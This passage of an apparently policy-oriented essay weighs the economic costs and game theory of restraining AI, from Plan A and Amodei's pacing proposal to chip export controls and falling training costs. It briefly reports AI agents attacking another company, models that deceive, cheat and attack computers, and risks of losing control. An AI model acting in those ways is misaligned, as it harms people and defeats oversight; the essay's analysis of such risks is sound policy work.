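4. The company has 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay.

If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months would be too short even if the company did only safety research. The company must also develop the model, so it needs somewhat higher productivity than that.

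Gan proposes that the company do safety research first and then develop its models on the original timetable, starting late. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to the timetable with an eighth of its compute instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier. It can use the rest to improve safety.

If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers then lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of it are enough, and customers lose about 4%.

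On Jones's figures, nobody should accept a 75% risk of extinction in exchange for higher consumption, but many people should accept an 8% risk. With γ at 1, a 75% risk would be worth taking only if consumption rose about 66 million-fold, and with γ at 2 or 3 no gain would be large enough. An 8% risk would be worth taking if consumption rose by about 70% with γ at 1, or slightly more than doubled with γ at 2. With γ at 3, an 8% risk would be just too high for any gain to justify.

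The scenario assumes a level of productivity in safety research that nobody has measured. If the research is much less productive than that, the regulator must either accept more danger or allow a delay of years. Slowing down also adds risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of having a dangerous one in use, and a slower pace exposes the world to the second risk for longer. A delay therefore helps only if researchers learn enough in the meantime.

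### Limits on capability and limits on growth

A limit on how capable AI may become need not restrict growth. Explosive growth requires many copies of an AI that can do people's jobs, but the AI doesn't have to be smarter than people. If governments let AI reach the level of a top human expert and then froze its capabilities there, companies could still run another billion copies.

Some limits on capability would increase the supply of AI workers at first. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals, as Gan describes it, would make companies devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to published safety research. In his full-speed scenario, customers get 45%, research into stronger models gets 50%, and safety gets 5%. Compared with that scenario, the rule would cut compute for research into stronger models by 90% and increase compute for customers by more than half.

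How much a limit on AI slows growth depends on the level at which it is set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that freezing AI at its mid-2026 level would still transform society about as much as the internet did, but over 20 years. Few people would call growth on that scale explosive. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* suggests how much growth might be lost if AI were frozen below the level of a human worker. It simulates the American economy with AI that can act by itself and with AI that remains a tool for people. Annual growth in the simulations is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with independent AI, although the median difference is only 2.6.

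A limit on growth would have to restrict the number of AI workers, the number of robots, or the jobs they may do, but it need not limit how capable AI becomes. If a country banned AI from every paid job outside the AI companies, growth would stay low while those companies kept building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. Such a ban would do almost nothing for people worried about losing control of AI.

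### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI has limits of both kinds. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes year by year what would happen if governments followed its recommendations, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, publish all AI research and let each other inspect their data centres. AI capability rises under a shared ceiling and pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use billions of copies of these systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas AI Futures Project expects it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

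According to a footnote in the scenario, world output still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production. That is roughly 70% a year, more than twice the threshold for explosive growth.

Other accounts of the scenario give different figures, mostly for the United States, but all the figures describe explosive growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, reports growth of a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, give about 85% by 2032–33.

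Growth stays this high because the limit is very loose. The scenario's governments make companies buy permits for robots and computing power, but let the total stock of both quadruple every year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, about half the number of Americans who have jobs today. At the permitted pace there would be more than a billion by 2034. To keep a fully automated economy from growing by more than 30% a year, governments would have to hold the growth of its machines to about 30% a year, rather than the 300% the scenario allows, and to less if technology was improving.

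The cap does limit the number of robots in the scenario, and growth would have been even faster without it. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000, so permits for 80 million would cost $16 trillion, roughly half of current American output. Companies must expect enormous profits from each robot to pay that much.

The cap is meant to prevent another arms race rather than to keep growth ordinary. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that uneven growth could start one. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise ninefold in ten years. Governments therefore also confine AI-run industry to special zones, where the other countries can watch it. The cap would also help if the deal collapsed, because a country with fewer robots would take longer to rebuild its chip factories.

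#### What the economics gets wrong, according to its critics

Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #41*, finds the economics absurd in a scenario where growth reaches 50% in 2032 and then averages 100% until 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He accepts that superintelligence may come soon, but thinks the public would rebel long before most people had lost their jobs. He notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect shop workers.

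This objection is stronger against the scenario's politics than against its arithmetic. If voters reacted as he expects, they would restrain AI far more than the treaty does, and for reasons unrelated to safety. The scenario partly answers this with a citizen's dividend that makes people rich without working, though they would have to trust governments to keep paying it.

*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts growth of 30 to 60% a year under the restrictions that governments would probably adopt. It expects a cap on robots to slow growth considerably and to be the hardest part of an international deal to negotiate. A cap per person would erode China's lead in robots, while one based on existing numbers would preserve it. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

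Most economists would object much earlier. Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely throughout the period the scenario covers. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, experts expect American growth of only about 4% a year even if AI soon surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. If they are right, a rule that lets the number of robots quadruple every year would rarely limit how many are built, and Plan A would barely reduce growth. The scenario assumes an economic model in which growth explodes, so it can't show that this will happen. But it does show that people can believe in explosive growth and want to slow AI by a decade without seeing a contradiction.

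### Amodei's case for pacing

Plan A calls for ten years, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for much less. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training or technical progress.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI has advanced far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

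Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, which makes them worth studying. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

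His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic has committed itself to this and wants governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because of the legal obstacles to cooperation between competitors.
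3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the plan because he runs a leading American AI company. He writes that coordinated pacing would let the leading companies do this work without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. But the plan could only work with coordination, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to competitors.

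He expects great benefits from AI and does not want to forgo them. Moll and Imas report that he thinks it could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. At 15% growth, a two-year delay would leave output on any given date about a quarter lower than without the delay. At 30%, output would be about 40% lower. These losses are enormous, but the growth rate after the delay would be the same. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since companies could spend the two years putting existing models to use.

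### What else restraint could cost

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the basic case for restraint is simple. Making AI safe takes time, and if each new level of capability arrives before people have learned to control it, they will eventually lose control. AI can speed up safety research, but the time available for it still matters. Carlsmith writes that anyone who admits that people could lose control but still rejects any restraint has a plan "to die" in the cases where restraint is necessary. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

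He is more confident about "building the brakes" than about using them. A government that develops the ability to stop AI can wait for stronger evidence before stopping it, and gives up little growth in the meantime. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI a good deal as it approached the power to transform the world.

He has doubts about how restraint would work in practice. Governments can find and count chips, but better training methods are much harder to detect or prevent, and they make every chip outside the agreement more dangerous. A simple halt is also easier to design than an agreement that lets safety research continue and allows new models when they are safe. Judging whether a rival's model is safe may require access to its technical secrets.

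This problem of approval also affects growth. Under a simple halt, nobody has to decide when AI is safe enough, but people miss out on whatever benefits better AI would have brought. Plan A is more difficult because two rival governments must agree each time they raise the ceiling.

Slower growth may not be the most serious harm from restraint. Carlsmith worries most about power, because an international body that decides who may build advanced AI, or a handful of companies permitted to build it, might be very hard to hold to account. Restraint could also help authoritarian countries if it slowed their rivals more. A badly designed restriction might provoke a backlash and leave nobody safer. Delay would also mean more deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

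A pause may also make progress more abrupt when it ends, because chips keep accumulating while it lasts. A temporary ban on use may end in a burst of growth for much the same reason. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if Plan A's agreement broke down, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal. That would slow the resumed race, but it would also destroy most of the AI workers the economy had come to depend on.

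### How long a safety restraint would last

People who want to slow AI for safety disagree about how long the slowdown needs to last, in large part because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

| Proposal | Delay or duration | What it would restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | Up to 1 year | Each stage of development |
| Amodei | 1–2 years | Progress towards critical capability |
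| Plan A | 10 years | Superintelligence |
| Plan A with less compute | 15–30 years | Supply of chips, while methods improve |
| Plan S | More than 25 years | Nearly all AI research |

The last two rows come from discussion among readers and contributors after AI Futures Project published the scenario. Plan S is a near-total halt of unspecified length, which the scenario presents as the best alternative to Plan A. The 25-year figure is the time some of its supporters hope to gain, so some people who want restraint for safety want it to last longer than a few years.

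Plan A aims to avoid such long delays for practical reasons. Alexander argues that over several decades the agreement would probably lapse, hidden projects could catch up, and cheaper technology would put dangerous AI within many more people's reach. He therefore wants to finish the work within a decade or two. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, though he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers might manage it in a few years. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if they fail.

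Governments can lift a safety restriction once researchers know how to control superintelligence. A restriction meant to keep growth near 3% would have to stay in place for as long as AI could do people's jobs, because growth would take off whenever the restriction ended. It would also have to take effect much earlier, when AI can replace ordinary workers. Plan A's pause comes after that point, so even if it lasted for fifty years, it would not stop robots and expert-level AI from multiplying.

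## What happens when some countries stay out

Plan A assumes that the United States and China both sign. If either stayed out, or a few smaller countries did, the restraint would bind only part of the world economy. Holdouts, the countries or firms that do not take part, raise world growth directly because their own output keeps accelerating. They also attract activity that other countries have restricted. Economists call this shift leakage. In climate policy, for example, a tax on emissions in one country can drive steelmaking to another.

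### How restricted activity moves

If a rule ends 100 hours of AI work in one country and 40 of those hours move to other countries, leakage is 40%, and the rule has reduced the world's AI work by only 60 hours.

A company barred from training a model in one country can train it in another that has enough chips and electricity, and its researchers can follow. If the first country still lets people use the finished model, it loses some jobs and tax revenue but barely reduces AI's effect on output.

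Customers can also import AI services. A company barred from using AI to prepare its accounts can hire a foreign firm that uses it. The law could forbid this too, but inspectors would struggle to tell from the accounts whether a person or a machine had prepared them.

A country that restricts AI can also face cheaper imports of physical goods. Suppose a chair costs $100 to make at home, including $60 for labour. If a foreign factory uses AI and robots to cut the labour cost to $6 and pays $10 for shipping, its chair costs $56. The domestic factory must close or persuade its government to tax the foreign chair or repeal the restriction.

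Prices can cause leakage even if nobody moves. When restraining countries buy fewer chips, chips get cheaper, and holdouts can afford more of them.

### How quickly holdouts come to dominate

Suppose that countries with 80% of world output hold their growth at 3%, while the other 20%, roughly China's share, grows at 30%. World growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by output:

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%

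The holdouts' share of world output keeps rising after the first year, because their output grows by about 26% a year relative to everyone else's (1.30 / 1.03 = 1.26). After six years, they produce more than the rest of the world combined. After about eight, they account for 63% of world output and world growth passes 20%.

| Years after the restraint begins | World growth if holdouts start at 20% of output | If they start at 5% | If they start at 1% |
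|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 27.1% | 20.1% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 29.0% | 25.9% | 16.9% |

Halving the holdouts' initial share of world output delays the acceleration in growth by only about three years. World growth passes 20% after about 15 years if the holdouts start with 5% of output, and after 22 years if they start with 1%. Restraint would also get harder to defend at home, because after ten years output would have risen nearly 14-fold in the holdouts and by a third in the restraining countries.

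The calculation assumes that the two groups don't trade and that the holdouts need nothing from the restraining countries. Leakage would make the holdouts grow faster, but a shortage of imported chips, machine tools or minerals would slow them. Self-sufficiency is especially doubtful for small countries. A holdout with 1% of world output would have to grow about 320-fold in 22 years, to more than three times current world output, and it probably wouldn't have room for the factories.

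If the countries that stay out could grow only 10% a year because they depend on the others, world growth could never exceed 10%. Even if they started with 20% of world output, world growth would be only 6.4% after twenty years. How fast these countries can grow on their own therefore matters more than how many of them there are.

### The race as a two-country game

Whether a country stays out depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models this as a game between two equal countries. Each chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. One of them then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

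The winner receives A and the loser B. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the harm from a more dangerous AGI.

In this example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table shows one country's payoff when the cost of danger is low (c = 10) and high (c = 40).

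| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Restrains | 74 | 44 |
| Restrains | Accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 20 |

At the low cost, each country does better to accelerate whether its rival restrains itself (74 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 26). Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had restrained themselves, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At the high cost, a country does better to restrain itself if its rival does (60 against 44), so mutual restraint is stable once the two countries reach it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country still does better to accelerate if its rival does (20 against −4).

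The game changes from one kind to the other when c passes (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the value of the better odds a country gets by accelerating alone. Here that value is 24. A country should restrain only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 24/c, which is 60% at c = 40 and 10% at c = 240.

The game fits restraint for safety much better than restraint to protect jobs. If c is zero, two racing countries do exactly as well as two careful ones, so a treaty between them would achieve nothing. A government that restricts AI to protect its doctors' jobs gives other governments no reason to join in.

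Abraham and colleagues also let countries earn returns from AI while they wait for AGI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return per round when both restrain, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c at 40 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, the left side is about −1.8. Restraint then lasts only if F, the extra gain per round from accelerating alone, is no more than 1.8, which is small compared with the prize of 100. F could easily be much larger if faster development brought explosive growth before AGI. Fear of catastrophe might then fail to prevent a race that it would have prevented if winning were the only reward.

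#### Does more fear produce more restraint?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries may race however large the catastrophe would be. As the table shows, once a rival has accelerated, both countries bear the danger anyway, so c drops out of the comparison. The result assumes that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if a second racer added to the risk.

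In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) change that assumption by making the danger depend on how careful the winner was. A country that holds back may therefore still win and make the outcome safe. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

When two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part in who wins, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both countries race. Above about 8.9 times, each holds back even if the other races. Between the thresholds, each holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. When luck matters more, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one country is well ahead, it may hold back while the other races to catch up.

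One of the two countries still wins even when both hold back, so the model supports a slower and safer race better than it supports a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and government action since 2023. The government action is weak evidence of a lasting change, because Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

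### More racers, better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such races, which allows any number of competitors. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

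With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Each country that stays out and has a serious AI programme adds another team to the race, which in most cases increases the danger. Knowing how capable rivals are also increases it, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. When capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins, extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability, since the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

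The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Countries that learn each other's capabilities may find a large gap and race less hard, or find a small one and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities makes a race safer than secrecy, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

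The American atomic bomb project shows how harmful ignorance of a rival can be. The United States pursued the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to help had he known that Germany would fail.

Companies face the same pressures as countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

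Their model also complicates the case for limiting chips. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A chip limit could therefore slow AGI development in a country that stays out, but also make any AGI built there more dangerous.

How quickly each side learns that the other has stopped also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep improving a technology until they choose to stop. Each improvement raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm instantly sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.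 Enough distrust makes it the only one, because neither firm believes that the other would stop in response to its own stopping.

Faster detection does not always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. How countries could check on each other is part of the question of whether an agreement can last.

### Making it costly or difficult to stay out

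Countries that restrain AI could put pressure on those that don't, though the holdout calculation assumes that outsiders are free to do as they like. Large markets can demand compliance from anyone who sells there. The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws already apply to foreign developers with local users, and a stricter law could require those developers to obey a training limit everywhere. Such a law would put the most pressure on companies that earn much of their income in the restraining countries, and the least on state-backed laboratories that sell nothing there.

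A group of countries could also put tariffs on all goods from holdouts. Customs officers would then not have to work out which goods AI had made. The tariffs would also reduce leakage, because goods from holdouts would lose some of their price advantage.

Whether a tariff would persuade a holdout to join depends on how much growth AI offers. Suppose a country exports a fifth of its output and tariffs cost it half of those sales, so its output falls by 10%. If AI lets it grow at 30% a year instead of 3%, it makes up the loss in less than six months. If AI adds only one percentage point to its growth, this takes about eleven years. Trade penalties could therefore enforce restraint if AI raised growth modestly, but they would be far too weak if it caused explosive growth. In that case they would also become weaker over time, because the restraining countries' share of the world market would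 shrink. With holdouts growing at 30% and restraining countries at 3%, the restraining countries' share would fall from 80% to less than half in six years.

Withholding chips reduces what a holdout country can gain from AI instead of outweighing that gain. The supply chain depends on unusually few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The few governments with authority over these companies could, in principle, limit how many AI workers other countries can run.

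### What chip export controls had achieved by late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which is the best available test. China has much less computing power than it would probably have bought otherwise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, 2.7 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) from counting chips and 2.8 million from adding up the work they do. The first figure includes computing that Chinese users rent from Western cloud companies. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the American supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

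Smugglers evade the controls on a large scale, however. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range rests on fairly direct evidence. The higher figures include an estimate of undetected smuggling.

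According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling is a problem. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has introduced software to help detect smuggling, but Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

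Governments also approve some chip exports. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant. The US government has since tightened controls on other routes. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes five prosecutions and a new licence requirement for shipments to five countries.

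#### China's own chips

Smuggling would matter less to China if it could make enough good chips itself, but so far it can't. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

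The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. It calculates that 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Huawei's processors. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make in quantity, so the number of finished processors could stay much lower.

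The chip export controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. Mills reports that they held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Withholding chips from a country that stays out makes its own chip industry more profitable each year, so the threat may become less effective the longer governments use it.

A chip shortage only delays a country's growth from AI, unless the shortage keeps getting worse. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. A country whose chip supply is a tenth of its rival's but grows at that pace would reach the rival's present level in about two and a half years. To keep a holdout's economic growth at ordinary rates for decades, suppliers would have to hold its chip supply nearly flat, or cut it further as more efficient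 training let each chip do more.

The countries that supply advanced chips would also have to be willing to withhold them from countries that stay out. Washington uses its export controls to stay ahead of China, and American companies have been free to buy as many chips as they can afford. If the United States restrained its own companies too, Nvidia would lose many of its best customers and have a stronger motive to lobby for sales abroad. If the United States itself stayed out, the rest of the world would have little to withhold except Taiwanese manufacturing and Dutch chipmaking machines, and both Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American military protection.

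## Falling training costs and the number of actors to restrain

Withholding chips from a country restrains it only while training a capable model takes a large number of chips, and that number keeps falling. In his 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that training costs were falling by roughly 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $40 million next year, $1 million in five years and about $10,000 in ten. He expected that within a decade most hobbyists would be able to afford training runs that only the largest technology companies could afford in 2023.

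If training costs fall far enough, a rule that binds a dozen companies today would have to bind millions of people. Costs have probably fallen even faster than Besiroglu thought. But a hobbyist who can train a model can't run it at the scale of an economy, and growth depends on how much work AI does, not on how many people own a copy.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and because researchers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer calculations, which is called algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain at 1.3 times from chips and 3 times from methods. Multiplied together, these gains cut costs by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a $100 million run costs $26 million after one year and less than $7 million after two. With better methods alone,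 a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Estimates of how fast chips' performance per dollar improves agree fairly well. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that prices halve every two and a half years, which implies a gain of 1.3 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds 1.49 times a year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely moved from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

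Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The older estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu cite are for computer vision. A 2020 estimate was that methods doubled in efficiency every 16 months, and their own 2022 estimate was every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months for the nine-month figure. Combined with cheaper chips, the two estimates imply that training costs fell by 55% or 70% a year, so 60% was a reasonable figure in 2023.

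### Why current estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted an equation to the performance of language models released between 2012 and 2023, accounting for each model's size and the amount of training data. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. The study covered only pre-training, not the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

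*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave a median fall of about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they considered the method unreliable.

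The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025), which uses the direct comparison as its main method. For each of a series of test scores, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, then measured how fast the compute fell. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold.

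Scher's results ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest series began with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute about a week later, too soon for training methods to have become ten times better. When a critic objected that such models distorted the result, Scher removed Grok 3 and one other model. The average fell to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. His best guess is 20-fold, and the well-known 60-fold figure is the top of the estimated range, not anyone's central estimate. The critic still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about thirteenfold over the following year.

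Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because Scher measured how fast followers catch up, and followers can use existing models. For example, they can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

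Newer models also use more compute after training. Scher compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to use because it wrote much more text for each answer, which offset part of the saving in training. Developers may also tune new models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

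Ho now guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

#### Do small developers get the same gains?

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with older and newer designs to see where efficiency gains came from. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM design in larger training runs. In Ho's account of the experiments, the newer design was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the move to transformers and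 a better balance between model size and data.

The extrapolation is bold, since it goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If it is roughly right, much of what looked like steady progress from new ideas came from companies making ever larger training runs. Measured at 10^23 operations, the gain is only about 2.2 times a year. Gundlach's later study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed.

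If future improvements also pay off mainly at large scale, hobbyists will gain less from them than large companies do, because hobbyists' training runs are small. A cap on the size of runs would also slow algorithmic progress, as would a halt to the frontier models from which followers distil. All the published rates describe a world in which companies are free to build larger models every year, so they probably overstate how fast a restriction would erode if most of the world observed it. But better data could still bring large gains at a fixed size, and Ho thinks data explains much of the recent progress.

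| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Equation fitted to pre-training results |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Equation fitted to combined test scores |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 | Direct comparison of models |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2-fold | None | Small experiments, extrapolated |
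| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Judgement from all the evidence |

### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold is set as a number of operations, so better training methods weaken it by letting a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the limit. Cheaper chips don't weaken it directly, but they let more people afford a training run of a given size.

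Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could enforce restrictions on training runs above about 10^27 operations "for some time", because such runs need so much equipment. A run of that size would occupy about 72,000 H100 chips for 100 days, based on their figures for the chip. If training methods became a thousand times more efficient, reaching the same capability would take about 72 chips for the same 100 days.

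| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a thousandfold fall | Time until a $100 million run costs $10,000, with chips also improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 6.2 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Even at the low end, training costs fall to a hobbyist's level several years sooner than Besiroglu predicted. The high end can't continue for long, because after four years of 60-fold annual improvement, a single H100 could do the work of the original 72,000-chip run in about half a day.

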